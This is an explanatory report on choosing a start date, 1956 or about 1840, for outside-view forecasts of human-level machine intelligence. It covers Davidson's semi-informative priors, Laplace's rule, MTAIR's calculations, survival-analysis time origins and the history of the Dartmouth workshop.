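# When did the pursuit of human-level machine intelligence begin? Choosing between 1956 and 1840 in forecasting

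## What is a start date for in a forecast of human-level machine intelligence?

Human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means machines that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. Scientists have openly pursued it since the 1950s, and people have forecast its arrival for about as long. Most forecasters extrapolate computing power, poll experts, or list what present systems still cannot do. A few set all of that aside and ask how long comparable undertakings took, then slightly lower the probability they give HLMI for every year in which people have wanted it and not got it.

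Counting those years requires a start date, from which each year without success counts as evidence. One candidate is 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire launched artificial intelligence as a field of research. Books on the subject, such as *Learning to Play* (2026), still date the field from that summer. Another is about 1840, the rough end of the Industrial Revolution, which suits a forecaster who thinks of HLMI as the next upheaval on the scale of farming or the factory. Starting in 1840 instead of 1956 adds 116 years of failure to the count.

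### The goal and the outside view

The definition of HLMI given above comes from Tom Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* (2021), the summary of a longer study he wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Davidson calls it artificial general intelligence (AGI). Other forecasters use different thresholds. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked researchers when unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) asked most of its respondents about a lower threshold, at which machines do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (2015), Muehlhauser suggested 95% of occupations and allowed the machine to cost up to 10,000 times as much as the worker, a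 price at which it would fail Davidson's test.

These differences matter a good deal when comparing surveys, but less for a forecast built on elapsed time, because no machine had met any of the definitions by 2020, when Davidson's count stops. Davidson lists this insensitivity as a weakness of his method, since making the target slightly easier or harder would probably not change the rough historical judgements the forecast relies on.

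Davidson's approach is an example of what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called the outside view, which forecasts from similar past cases rather than from the details of how the goal might be reached. The inside view maps out the steps to HLMI and estimates how long each will take. To show what the outside view leaves out, Davidson imagines a person who went into isolation when AI research began. Once a year this person hears how many researchers and how much computation the field is using, and that nobody has built HLMI yet, but hears nothing about what the machines can do. Davidson estimates the probability this person should give to HLMI by some later year. He offers that estimate as a starting point, which evidence about actual progress can then raise or lower.

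The isolated forecaster still has to decide which past cases are similar enough to HLMI to inform the forecast. A set of such cases is called a reference class, and HLMI fits into several. Davidson uses four. He gives the most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build (the research-field class) and some weight to technological changes that transformed work and society (the transformation class). He gives little weight to other technologies that scientists are now working towards, and the least to notable mathematical conjectures.

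### Laplace's rule and its trouble with first years

A reference class gives an idea of how hard the goal is. The forecaster also needs a rule for learning from failure, and Davidson begins with the oldest one available, which comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's sunrise problem. Suppose all you know about the universe is that the sun has risen on each of the N days so far. How likely is it to rise tomorrow?

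The obvious answer is the share of past days on which it rose, but that gives 100% after only two mornings. Laplace instead treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and took every value of that chance between 0 and 1 to be equally likely at the outset (a uniform prior). Updating on the record then gives his rule of succession:

chance of success on the next trial = (successes so far + 1) / (trials so far + 2)

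After two sunrises in two days, the rule gives a probability of 3/4 that the sun will rise the next day. After N sunrises in N days, it gives (N + 1)/(N + 2), which approaches 1 without reaching it. The extra 1 and 2 can be read as coming from two imaginary observations, a success and a failure, made before the first real one.

Forecasting HLMI is like the sunrise problem, except that every trial so far has been a failure. Davidson treats each calendar year as one trial and counts from the end of 1956, which gives 64 trials and no success by the end of 2020. The chance of HLMI in 2021 is therefore 1/66. If it does not arrive that year, the chance for 2022 is 1/67, and so on. The chance that it does not arrive in any of the sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. Neighbouring terms cancel to leave 65/81, or about 80%, so the chance of HLMI by the end of 2036 is about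 20%.

The start date enters this sum only through the number 64, but it has a large effect. Davidson's full study, *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, reruns the calculation from other dates. A start in 1800 gives 7% and a start in 2000 gives 43%, so two forecasters who agreed on every fact about machines could differ sixfold because they chose different start dates.

Davidson rejects the 20%, though, because the rule makes early success too likely, a problem that has little to do with the start date. Before any trial has taken place, the rule gives (0 + 1)/(0 + 2), or one half. At the end of 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, it would have given a 50% chance of HLMI by the end of 1957, 91% within ten years and 95% within twenty. Some people at the time expected human-level machines within twenty years, according to *Learning to Play*, but an outside view should be more cautious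 than they were, because ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first decade.

The 64 years of disappointment have corrected only part of the early optimism. A forecaster who starts from a more sensible figure and then sees the same 64 failures ends up well below 20%, as the next calculation will show. Under Laplace's rule, those failures are the only reason to doubt success next year, but there was plenty of reason for doubt before anyone had failed.

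Laplace's rule works only where the length of the record is our main evidence. It amounts roughly to expecting something that has lasted some time to last about as long again. Davidson illustrates this limit with a building finished a month ago. The rule would predict its demolition in about a month, which is absurd because we know how long buildings usually stand.

Another defect is that the answer depends on the length chosen for a trial. The chance of success in the first decade is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials, and the history of AI gives no reason to prefer either length.

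### First-trial probability and virtual successes

Davidson's repair keeps Laplace's machinery and replaces the opening assumption. In place of one half, the forecaster chooses a first-trial probability, the chance of success assigned to the first trial before any failure has been seen. Write it as 1/N. (N now measures expected difficulty and no longer counts sunrises.) A second setting, the number of virtual successes, fixes how slowly the estimate falls as failures accumulate. With v virtual successes and n failures on the record:

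chance of success on the next trial = 1 / (N + n/v)

Davidson sets v to 1 in most of his work. A first-trial probability of 1/300 is then equivalent to having seen one imaginary success and 299 imaginary failures before the start date. Adding the 64 real failures since 1956 lowers the chance of success in the next year from 1/300 to 1/364.

To get from one year to several, multiply the chances of failure as before. The terms cancel again, and the chance of at least one success within the next m trials is:

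m / (N − 1 + n + m)

With N = 300, n = 64 and m = 16, the formula gives 16/379, or 4.2%, which is Davidson's figure for HLMI by the end of 2036. With N = 2, it gives Laplace's 16/81. The formula also implies that the chance of success reaches 50% after N − 1 trials. A first-trial probability of 1/300 therefore represents the belief, before work began, that HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving within 299 years.

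Counting from the end of 1956 with one virtual success, the formula yields these values:

| First-trial probability | Chance within the first ten years | Chance in 2021, after 64 failures | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 1/66 | 20% |
| 1/50 | 17% | 1/114 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 1/164 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 3% | 1/364 | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1% | 1/1064 | 1.5% |

The 2021 column is the most relevant to the choice of start date. Sixty-four failures reduce Laplace's estimate to a thirty-third of its initial value, but they reduce an initial estimate of 1/300 by less than a fifth and one of 1/1000 hardly at all. A forecaster who always thought HLMI would be very hard learns little from a few decades without it, so the exact start of those decades has little effect on their estimate.

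Each year that passes without HLMI moves one trial from m to n, so the numerator shrinks while the denominator stays at 379. If 2026 ends without HLMI, the chance of seeing it by the end of 2036 is 10/379, or 2.6%.

The number of virtual successes matters less, within a reasonable range. If a forecaster starts at 1/100 and then sees fifty years of failure, the estimate falls to 1/150 with one virtual success, 1/200 with half of one, and 1/600 with a tenth of one. Davidson thinks the last is far too strong a reaction, because success in those fifty years was never very likely. With ten virtual successes the estimate falls only to 1/105, as though the forecaster had known almost exactly how hard the problem was. Davidson settles on a range from 0.5 to 1. At a first-trial probability of 1/300, moving from 1 to 0.5 lowers the forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%. The formula divides the number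 of failures by the number of virtual successes. With half a virtual success, 64 failed years therefore count as 128, so a choice that looks purely technical can have the same effect as an earlier start date.

Davidson uses the reference classes to choose a first-trial probability of 1/300. This input affects the forecast more than any other. He thinks it would be wrong to give a serious scientific field only a tiny chance of reaching one of its central aims in a century of effort, and 1/300 gives it a 25% chance. His preferred range is wide, from 1/1000 to 1/100, and he calls every argument behind it fairly weak.

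The method also keeps the forecast from depending on whether a trial lasts a month or a year. A forecaster who first decides how likely success was in, say, the first twenty years of effort will pick a smaller first-trial probability for a month than for a year, which offsets the larger number of trials. This lets Davidson use trials that aren't units of time, such as a 1% increase in the total research effort so far. The AI field has grown faster than most, so more of these trials fit into each coming year, and his central estimate for 2036 rises from 4% to 8%.

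The framework assumes that the chance of success is constant. Davidson accepts that this is unrealistic, since scientists build on earlier work and the chance in 1960 was surely not the chance in 2020. He compared his framework with a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order and early success is nearly impossible. After a few decades of research in each model, the two agreed on the chance for the next trial to within a factor of two, because a forecaster who does not know how many steps remain must allow for the possibility that only one does. He tried only a few models of this kind, and the agreement holds only for someone who, like the isolated forecaster, has no idea how far along the field is.

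### Who pairs which date with which class

Davidson treats the start date as the point before which failure tells us very little about the chance of success afterwards. He uses one start date, 1956, for all four reference classes when he draws first-trial probabilities from them, and later varies it, trying 2000, 1945, 1650 and 5000 BC. His earlier test of Laplace's rule includes 1800, labelled "industrial revolution", but he does not connect that date with the transformation class.

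He instead uses that class to set a ceiling on the chance of HLMI in 1957. If the Neolithic (or Agricultural) Revolution and the Industrial Revolution are the only two transformations on record, and if such events are more likely in years of faster technological progress, then the chance of a new one in 1957 was between 1/40 and 1/130. HLMI would be one such transformation, so its own chance in that year should have been no higher. The class therefore limits N but does not affect n.

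The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project paired 1840 with the transformation class. According to the abstract of its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the project set out to map the main hypotheses and disagreements in debates about catastrophic risk from AI, and to turn the map into software that can take probabilities. The dates appear in an earlier forum post from the project, *Paths To High-Level Machine Intelligence*, shared by Daniel Eth (2021). At that time the project was presenting what its introduction, *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, calls a preliminary version of the model. The post uses "high-level" rather than "human-level" machine intelligence and defines it as covering almost all economically relevant information-processing tasks that humans perform, which is close enough to HLMI for the present purpose.

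Most of the post concerns the inside view, with separate models for routes such as deep learning and brain emulation. Eth and the other contributors also include an outside view based on Davidson's, with some simplifications. They keep his two main classes and run a separate calculation for each.

For the research-field class, they take three sample projects. Scientists harnessed nuclear energy after roughly 8 years of serious pursuit and created the internet after perhaps 30, while about 50 years of work on a cure for cancer had not produced one. Two successes in 88 project-years give a baseline success rate of about 2.3% a year. They present the list as an illustration and call the example dubious. Three cases are too few for a reliable baseline, since removing the nuclear project lowers it by almost half.

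The transformation class needs different treatment. Only the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions belong to it, and a simple count of years would drown in the hundreds of thousands that passed before anyone farmed. The contributors therefore measure the intervals in doublings of the world economy. They put between 2 and 10 doublings before the Agricultural Revolution, depending on when one thinks humans began, and about 8 between it and the Industrial Revolution. Taking 6 as the middle of the uncertain range gives two transformations in 14 doublings, or about 14% per doubling. They convert this at 3% growth a year into a baseline of about 0.7% a year. (The exact conversion is nearer 0.66%, but the difference hardly affects the result.)

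They argue that the criteria for a start date should match those used for other members of the same class, but can differ between the two classes. For the research-field class, the start date should be when scientists began to pursue HLMI about as seriously as they pursued nuclear energy in the mid-1930s or a cure for cancer in the 1970s. The paper says this was "arguably" 1956. For the transformation class, they choose the end of the Industrial Revolution, about 1840, because this treats each transformation as "attempted" (their quotation marks) from the end of the one before. They don't explain why they place the end of the Industrial Revolution around 1840.

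The remaining calculation uses Davidson's formula with one virtual success. The contributors set N so that the chance of success reaches 50% after the time the baseline implies, which makes N about 44 for the research-field class and 143 for the transformation class. They then add the years of failure up to 2022. Counting from 1956 gives 66 years, so the chance of HLMI in 2022 is 1/(44 + 66), or 0.9%. Counting from 1840 gives 182 years, so the chance is 1/(143 + 182), or 0.3%.

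The two results differ by a factor of three because the transformation class starts from a lower baseline and has a longer record of failure. In both calculations, the years of failure outnumber N, so the estimate has fallen to less than half its initial value. With Davidson's baseline of 1/300, the failures since 1956 reduced the estimate by less than a fifth. The start date therefore affects the estimate more in the MTAIR model than in Davidson's, which it imitates. The MTAIR contributors also offer their baselines only as sketches.

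They also plan to run both calculations again, counting each doubling of computing power as a trial instead of each year, in case hardware drives progress. The start dates stay the same, but the number of trials since each date changes, and the number of future trials depends on how fast computing power grows.

Eth and the other contributors concede that picking a start date is "necessarily somewhat arbitrary". Their principle of consistency narrows the choice only to the extent that one can tell when a pursuit became serious. For the research-field class, they decide this by comparison with nuclear energy and cancer research, but they don't state a test that a date must pass.

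## What makes a date count as the start of a serious pursuit?

At least four tests could decide when a pursuit became serious:

- Goal: by that date, someone had stated the aim explicitly.
- Effort: an organised group with money was working towards it.
- Means: the tools needed for success existed or were within reach.
- Evidence: failure before the date tells us very little about the chances after it.

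Davidson defines the start date by the evidence test and thinks of it as when serious AI research began. He doesn't list the other three tests, which this report reconstructs from the reasons he gives for other choices. For example, he argues that HLMI belongs in the research-field class because several well-funded organisations are explicitly trying to build it, which covers the goal and effort tests. He also bases one of the later start dates he tries on the price of computing power, which falls under the means test.

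The tests can give very different dates. Alchemists openly sought to turn lead into gold, and some had royal patrons, so goal and effort both put the start of alchemy in the Middle Ages or earlier. But turning one element into another takes nuclear reactions, which nobody could bring about until the twentieth century. Davidson remarks that a forecast for alchemy would need a much earlier start date than one for HLMI. He seems to be using the test of effort, since a test of means would put the start of alchemy within a few decades of 1956.

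### Why the evidence test comes first

Each year added to n, the number of failures, is evidence that HLMI is hard to build, so a year should be included only if someone could have succeeded that year had HLMI been easy.

Suppose you want to know how well the fish bite in a certain pond, and you hear that nobody caught anything there in March. That is evidence about the fish only if the pond had been stocked by then and somebody was fishing there.

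Let p be the unknown chance of success in a year of real opportunity. Such a year ends in failure with probability 1 − p, so each failed year shifts belief towards smaller values of p. In a year when success was impossible, failure was certain whatever the value of p, so that year should not change belief about p. A year with a tenth of the usual opportunity should count as about a tenth of a failure.

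Effort and means matter because they help show which years offered a real opportunity. A stated goal is weaker evidence, since people can announce an aim and do nothing about it, or reach it while working on something else. Stated goals are mainly useful for working out what a research group was trying to do.

Taken literally, Davidson's definition is too easy to satisfy. Both 5000 BC and the last ice age would qualify, because failure before then is almost no evidence about the chance of success today. His formula supplies the rest of the requirement by treating every year after the start date as an equal opportunity for success. A good start date is therefore the latest one that satisfies the definition. Starting earlier counts years in which nobody could have succeeded, and starting later discards informative failures.

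A forecaster can also account for early failures by choosing a lower first-trial probability instead of counting them as trials. Davidson compares two people who use one virtual success. The first began with a first-trial probability of 1/10 and has seen ten failures, while the second began with 1/20 and has seen none. Both now put the chance of success at 1/20, and ten more failures would lower both estimates to 1/30. Davidson applies this to HLMI in a footnote to the version of the study on Open Philanthropy's website, where he says that anyone who takes the failures of ancient times seriously can keep 1956 as the start date and lower the first-trial probability.

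So nobody can judge a start date without knowing which first-trial probability goes with it. Davidson chose 1/300 with the first year of a serious scientific field in mind. A forecaster who moves the start date to 1650 and keeps 1/300 gives HLMI the same chance of arriving in 1651 as Davidson gave it for 1957. Lowering the first-trial probability because people had already failed for centuries, and then adding those centuries to n, counts the same evidence twice.

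### Time zero in survival analysis

Statisticians who study waiting times also have to choose a start date. Their field, survival analysis, deals with the time until an event, such as a death, a relapse or a new job. Here, the event would be the arrival of HLMI. According to Columbia Public Health's *Time-To-Event Data Analysis*, researchers need to clearly define the event, the time scale and the time origin, or start date.

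*Survival Analysis*, by Suárez, Pérez and colleagues, lists birth, diagnosis, the start of therapy and exposure to a toxin as possible origins for measuring survival time. One patient could therefore have four survival times, some of them decades apart. O'Reilly's *The Origin of Time*, a textbook extract, calls the choice of origin "more problematic" than the choice of unit, such as years or days, which makes little practical difference to the usual models.

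The definition closest to the evidence test is in Stata's *Glossary*, written for users of a statistics program, which defines time zero as "the time when failure first became possible". A tumour cannot come back until surgeons have removed it, so a study of recurrence can count from the operation and ignore the years before it. Patients have their operations on different dates, but their waiting times are comparable because time zero means the same thing for all of them. The MTAIR contributors ask for the same consistency when they match the start date for HLMI to those for nuclear energy and cancer research.

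Under Stata's definitions, a person can be at risk for a while, then not at risk, then at risk again. Davidson's basic trial, a calendar year of sustained research, allows the same gaps because a year with no research would not count. Statisticians also keep information from before time zero. A study that counts from a cancer diagnosis might still record whether the patient used to smoke. A forecaster can similarly treat the centuries before a start date as a reason to choose a lower first-trial probability.

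The role of a start date is clear in survival analysis, but the method can't determine one for HLMI. Even in medicine, the starting point can be unclear, as Clayton (1982) warned about studies that follow a population to see who falls ill. A statistician with thousands of patients can at least check whether age or time since diagnosis better predicts death. That check isn't possible for HLMI, which is a single case and had not been achieved when Davidson stopped counting.

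### The tests applied to six dates

Davidson tries four alternatives to 1956 in his main comparison and mentions 1966 elsewhere. The table also includes the years of Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine because they are close to 1840, though Davidson doesn't consider them. He doesn't score any date against a list of tests, so the verdicts here are a reconstruction.

| Date | What happened | Goal stated? | Organised effort? | Means within reach? | Evidence test |
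|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | People were already trying to save labour | No | No | No | Far too early |
| About 1650 | Philosophers modelled reasoning as symbol handling | Partly | No | No | Too early |
| 1837–1843 | Babbage described his engine and Lovelace published notes on it | No | No | Only on paper | Too early |
| 1945 | Engineers built a digital computer | Rarely | Yes, for other purposes | In part | Close |
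| 1966 | AI research reached its tenth year | Yes | Yes | By assumption | Passes if success was impossible until then |
| 2000 | Brain-scale computing became affordable | Yes | Yes | Hardware, by one estimate | Passes if HLMI needs that much computing |

Davidson has an imagined critic argue for a start date of 5000 BC, but doesn't explain the choice of year. The critic's case is that people have tried to automate parts of their work since society began, and HLMI would automate all of it, so AI research is the latest stage of a very old project. This argument is weak because saving labour has little in common with building a mind, except that both reduce human work. The first people to hitch an ox to a plough saved a lot of work but learned nothing about thinking. Early farmers would have failed to build HLMI whether the problem was easy or hard for people with computers, so their failure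 is no evidence either way.

A start in 5000 BC is also hard to reconcile with a constant yearly chance of success. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that the combination would make HLMI as likely in any ancient year as it is today. Davidson therefore counts each ancient year as a small fraction of a modern one, because technology advanced much more slowly then by every measure he knows of.

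The 1650 date marks roughly when philosophers began trying to, in Davidson's words, "represent rational thought as a symbolic system". He names none of them, but Thomas Hobbes fits the description because he argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that reasoning is a kind of adding and subtracting. This date is a better candidate than 5000 BC, since the idea of programming a machine to think depends on the idea that thinking follows rules. But Hobbes was describing reason and had no plan to build a machine that could reason. Nobody was paying a team to try, and the calculating machines of the time could do little more than add and subtract. A philosophical project can be serious without having any chance of producing a machine in a given year.

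Babbage, an English mathematician, described the Analytical Engine in 1837. It would have been a general-purpose computer made of gears, with punched cards for its instructions and a separate store for its numbers. Ada Lovelace suggested in her notes of 1843 that such a machine might compose music, but she denied that it could originate anything, so she was hardly proposing HLMI as a goal. The British government had paid for Babbage's earlier, simpler machine, but gave up on it in 1842 and never funded the new one. Babbage built only small parts of the Analytical Engine. This date does better on means than any other before 1900, because Babbage had at least designed a programmable machine, though it would have been hopelessly slow.

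Babbage's work falls close to 1840 by coincidence, since the MTAIR contributors chose that year because it marks the end of the Industrial Revolution. Citing Babbage to defend 1840 means switching to the reference class of research fields, and the question is then whether his project was as serious as nuclear physics was in the 1930s.

Davidson gives 1945 as the date of the first digital computer, and Epoch AI considers it a reasonable alternative to 1956. The US Army paid for ENIAC, the best-known machine of that generation, to calculate artillery tables. The effort was organised and expensive, but it had a different aim, and only a few people wrote about intelligent machines in the following decade. 1945 is still a good candidate if a pursuit starts when the means become available, because later AI research has depended on digital computers. Davidson adds that there were no AI researchers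 or digital computers before 1940, which makes earlier dates even harder to defend if a trial is defined as a rise in research effort or computing power.

The next date, 1966, comes from one of Davidson's replies to the objection that a constant chance of success is unrealistic. He says that anyone who thinks success was impossible for the first ten years can start counting in 1966. He admits that this is not fully satisfactory, because the chance of success would have risen gradually instead of jumping from zero in 1966. He also thinks the delay can't be very long, because someone deeply uncertain about the difficulty of HLMI should not still give it a very low yearly chance thirty years after 1956.

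Davidson models a more gradual start by treating HLMI as several independent tasks that researchers must all complete. The yearly chance of success starts very low, rises for some decades and then slowly falls. He keeps the chance of success in the first century at about 25%, as in his central case. The chance of HLMI by the end of 2036 is then 4.2% with one task, 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. A slow start raises the forecast, as a later start date would, because it puts less of the chance of success in the early years, which have already passed.

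The date of 2000 depends on estimates that Davidson gives in another footnote to the Open Philanthropy version. His colleague Joe Carlsmith estimated that matching the human brain at cognitive tasks would probably take about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. Price data from AI Impacts, a research group, suggest that this much computing power first became available for $1 billion around 2000. On this view, researchers before then could not have succeeded because they lacked the computing power.

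But the date passes the evidence test only if HLMI needs about as much computing power as a brain. If better methods need much less, researchers might have succeeded in the 1980s, and their failure should be counted. The date also depends on the chosen budget, and a smaller budget would make it later. Davidson also considers a stricter threshold, which assumes that developers would have to run a brain-sized system for at least two weeks to find its faults. That takes about 10<sup>21</sup> operations, so success would have been impossible until someone used that many to develop a single system. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 used about 300 times as many in 2020, so this start date is very recent.

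### Does a pursuit have a first day?

Research usually grows gradually from a few people's hobby into a profession, so it may be a mistake to look for the moment when it became serious. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* doubted that it makes sense to treat a "first trial" as clear-cut.

The commenter has a point about the history, but a forecaster can allow for it by giving some weight to several start dates. Davidson's central estimate puts 15% of the weight on a late start and the rest on 1956, while his high-end estimate puts 80% on late starts. His summary table labels the 15% as a start in 2000, but in the detailed inputs it belongs to the stricter threshold of two weeks' running time.

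The forecaster still has to choose the weights, and the absence of HLMI so far provides little evidence for correcting a bad choice. Suppose the forecaster gives 1956 and 2000 equal weight and uses a first-trial probability of 1/300 for both. If the count starts at the end of 1956, the chance of seeing no HLMI by the end of 2020 is 299/363, or 82%. If it starts at the end of 2000, the chance is 299/319, or 94%. Seeing no HLMI by the end of 2020 therefore changes the weights only from 50% each to 47% for 1956 and 53% for 2000.

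Another way to handle a gradual start is to weight the years, so that a year with little activity counts as only part of a trial. Weighting by the amount of research, which seems natural, still requires a starting point. Davidson defines a trial as a 1% rise in total research effort, so a field that grows at a steady percentage rate gets the same number of trials every year, even when hardly anyone is working in it. Counting from the first researcher would give an infinite number of trials, because any increase from zero is infinitely large in percentage terms. Davidson avoids this by assuming that a small amount of research had already taken place by 1956.

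Davidson has to make a similar choice for computing power, where his first trial is an increase in spending from $1 to $1.01 at 1956 prices. The $1 is arbitrary, but he found that starting from $10 or $100 would raise the forecast for 2036 by only about 1% or 2%.

Counting each year of a researcher's work as one trial would make the start date matter much less, because so few people were active in the early years. Davidson rejects this definition because, in a growing field, it concentrates the chance of success in a fairly narrow band of years, which he thinks is unreasonable for someone who doesn't know how hard HLMI is. It would also leave a forecaster as hopeful about the next year after a thousand years of failure as before, if the field had kept growing.

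## Why is 1956 used when the goal is seen as the aim of a research field?

Davidson justifies starting in 1956 in one sentence. He writes that most people think the field of AI began at Dartmouth that year, and that building AGI has been one of its central aims ever since. In a footnote, he quotes the workshop's proposal as evidence of that aim. The MTAIR contributors say only that scientists "arguably" became serious about HLMI then. Starting in 1956 therefore assumes that a serious field began that year and that it kept pursuing human-level machines. Historians dispute the first assumption, and some leaders in AI have complained that the field stopped pursuing that goal.

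### What happened at Dartmouth

In 1955 John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth, wanted to bring together scientists interested in thinking machines. McCarthy (1987), in *The Dartmouth Conference*, recalled hearing about a successful summer study on a defence topic at the RAND Corporation. He hoped that several people working full time on AI for a summer would make similar progress. Three others signed the proposal with him: Marvin Minsky, then a junior fellow at Harvard; Nathaniel Rochester, who had helped design IBM's 701 computer; and Claude Shannon of Bell Labs, the founder of information theory.

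In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed a two-month study by ten men. They started from the conjecture that scientists could in principle describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They would try to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. For the summer, they expected only a significant advance on at least one of these problems.

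"A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" listed seven topics: programming computers, language, networks of artificial neurons, the length of calculations, self-improvement, abstraction, and the role of randomness in creativity. The first topic matters for the start date because, according to the proposal, the main obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of the computers of 1955, even though those computers might be too slow and too small to simulate many higher functions of the brain.

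The Rockefeller Foundation funded the workshop without much enthusiasm. *Animo nullius* (Penn, 2023), a history that draws on the foundation's archive, reports that the organisers requested $13,500 and received $7,500. McCarthy remembered asking for $15,000, and doubted that they spent all of the grant. Robert Morison, who approved the money, thought that mathematical theories of the brain were still "pre-Newtonian" and called the grant a "modest gamble". To stop the group speculating too wildly about how the brain works, he urged the organisers to invite psychologists, but none came.

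*Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, by Grace Solomonoff, reconstructs the workshop from the best record of it, the notes of two participants, Ray Solomonoff and Trenchard More. The workshop ran from about 18 June to 17 August. McCarthy had expected six people to stay for the whole period, but only he, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff did. Ray Solomonoff listed twenty people who came at some point, many for a day or less. Between three and about eight people attended a typical session, and there were four throughout the fifth week.

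The participants never found a common project. On 7 August McCarthy asked the others about working on chess together. Minsky was strongly against it, Shannon doubted that chess had much to do with the problem, and Rochester was willing if nobody had a better idea. McCarthy later wrote that there was "no real joint work" and no report. Those already working on AI mostly continued with their own approaches, and those who had come from other subjects returned to their own fields.

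Still, the summer workshop had some results. Ray Solomonoff wrote a paper on machines that predict by induction, which eventually led to his mathematical theory of prediction. Minsky had the idea of letting a machine consult a diagram while proving geometry theorems. Rochester passed it on to Herbert Gelernter at IBM, who had a working program by 1959. McCarthy took the idea of processing lists of symbols from Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, and developed it into the programming language Lisp from 1958. He had wanted the name "artificial intelligence" to "nail the flag to the mast", and he thought it was the workshop's greatest contribution.

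### How 1956 does on the four tests

The goal test is whether anyone had stated the aim by then. The Dartmouth conjecture covers every feature of intelligence, which is why Davidson quotes it. *Ethics through the Facets of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues instead that a programme framed this way rules out general intelligence, meaning a model fully equivalent to the living thing it imitates. That goes too far, since a machine that simulated every feature of intelligence would not be missing any. But researchers could set out to simulate each feature separately without committing to combine them. The Dartmouth proposal also defined the problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human, and a good chess program might meet that definition.

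Simon, who had attended the workshop, stated the aim more clearly in 1960, when he predicted that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically able to replace people in "any and all human functions in organizations". This is close to Davidson's definition of AGI, although Simon did not predict that the machines would be as cheap as the people. So the aim, which was already implicit in 1955, was explicit by 1960.

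The Dartmouth workshop itself was a small effort. Three to eight people attended sessions over eight weeks, which adds up to 24 to 64 person-weeks, or roughly six to fifteen months of work for one person. The MTAIR contributors' standard for a serious pursuit is nuclear physics in the 1930s, which was a much bigger undertaking. But a sustained effort was forming around the workshop. McCarthy credits Newell and Simon with the first continuous work, from 1954, and calls Newell the first professional in computer-based AI. McCarthy and Minsky started a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1958, and by 1962 McCarthy had moved to Stanford and set up another. Penn reports that less than ten years after Dartmouth, the MIT group's annual budget was said to be in the millions of dollars. A forecaster who cares only about effort could reasonably start anywhere from 1954 to the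 early 1960s.

The means of pursuing the goal were only beginning to appear in 1956. The most advanced work anyone discussed that summer was the Logic Theorist, a program by Newell, Simon and Shaw that proved theorems in logic. In early 1956 they tested its first version by having Simon's wife, his children and some graduate students act out the parts of a computer. Moews and Shrager (2026) rebuilt that version and ran it, probably for the first time on a machine, in *Executable Archaeology*. A later version produced the program's first machine proof on a RAND computer in August 1956, during the workshop. It went on to prove 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on logic. The program was a real means of proving theorems, but nobody could know how much more HLMI would need.

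That uncertainty makes the years after 1956 informative. If HLMI had needed only a few good ideas about programming, as the proposers' remark about the main obstacle suggests, the people at RAND, MIT and Stanford were well placed to have those ideas and had machines to try them on. Their failure is evidence against the view that HLMI was easy. A failure in 1950 is much weaker evidence, because hardly anyone was trying full time.

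So the evidence test supports a date in the second half of the 1950s, but not 1956 in particular. If success was impossible in 1955, the workshop did not change that.

### Rival dates from 1943 to 1955

Historians raise more objections to 1956. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a model in which brain cells work as on-off switches, so that a network of them can carry out any operation in formal logic. In *Conjoined Twins* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), the historian Thomas Haigh describes how this paper influenced John von Neumann, who called the logical components of his 1945 design for a stored-program computer "neurons". 1943 is a natural starting date for anyone who thinks of HLMI as an artificial brain.

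Alan Turing's work suggests two more possible dates, 1948 and 1950. In a 1948 report, published only after his death, he discussed how a machine might learn and pointed out that a single universal machine could do the work of all others. *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008) quotes that passage. Turing's 1950 paper proposed judging a machine by whether it could pass for a human in written conversation. According to McCarthy, it was also the first to propose using stored-program computers for AI. Turing expected educated people to accept talk of machines thinking in another fifty years. He stated the goal earlier and more clearly than the Dartmouth organisers, but he had no research group working towards it.

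There were also meetings before Dartmouth. From 1946 to 1953, the Macy Foundation ran a series of conferences on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, where participants often argued about brains, computers and learning. In January 1951, the computing centre of France's national research organisation held a six-day conference in Paris that treated the computer as a model of the human mind. The Computer History Museum's *Thinking about Machines and Thinking* describes the conference, and IEEE Spectrum's *Cybernetics, Computer Design, and a Meeting of the Minds* calls it influential.

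These meetings differed from Dartmouth mostly in what came afterwards. Penn takes up the historian Andrew Pickering's argument that cybernetics faded because it had no university departments to train students, set a research agenda or award degrees. AI researchers could soon do all of this at MIT, Stanford and what became Carnegie Mellon. This supports a start in the late 1950s for the research-field class.

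Haigh adds that some enthusiasts of the 1940s believed thinking machines already existed. Edmund Berkeley, who wrote the first popular book on computers in 1949, counted any device as a mechanical brain if it could handle information and control the order of its own operations. By that definition, the goal had already been met, so later work could not fail to reach it. The Dartmouth group reserved "intelligence" for things computers could not yet do, such as learning and using language, which gave the field a goal it had not yet met.

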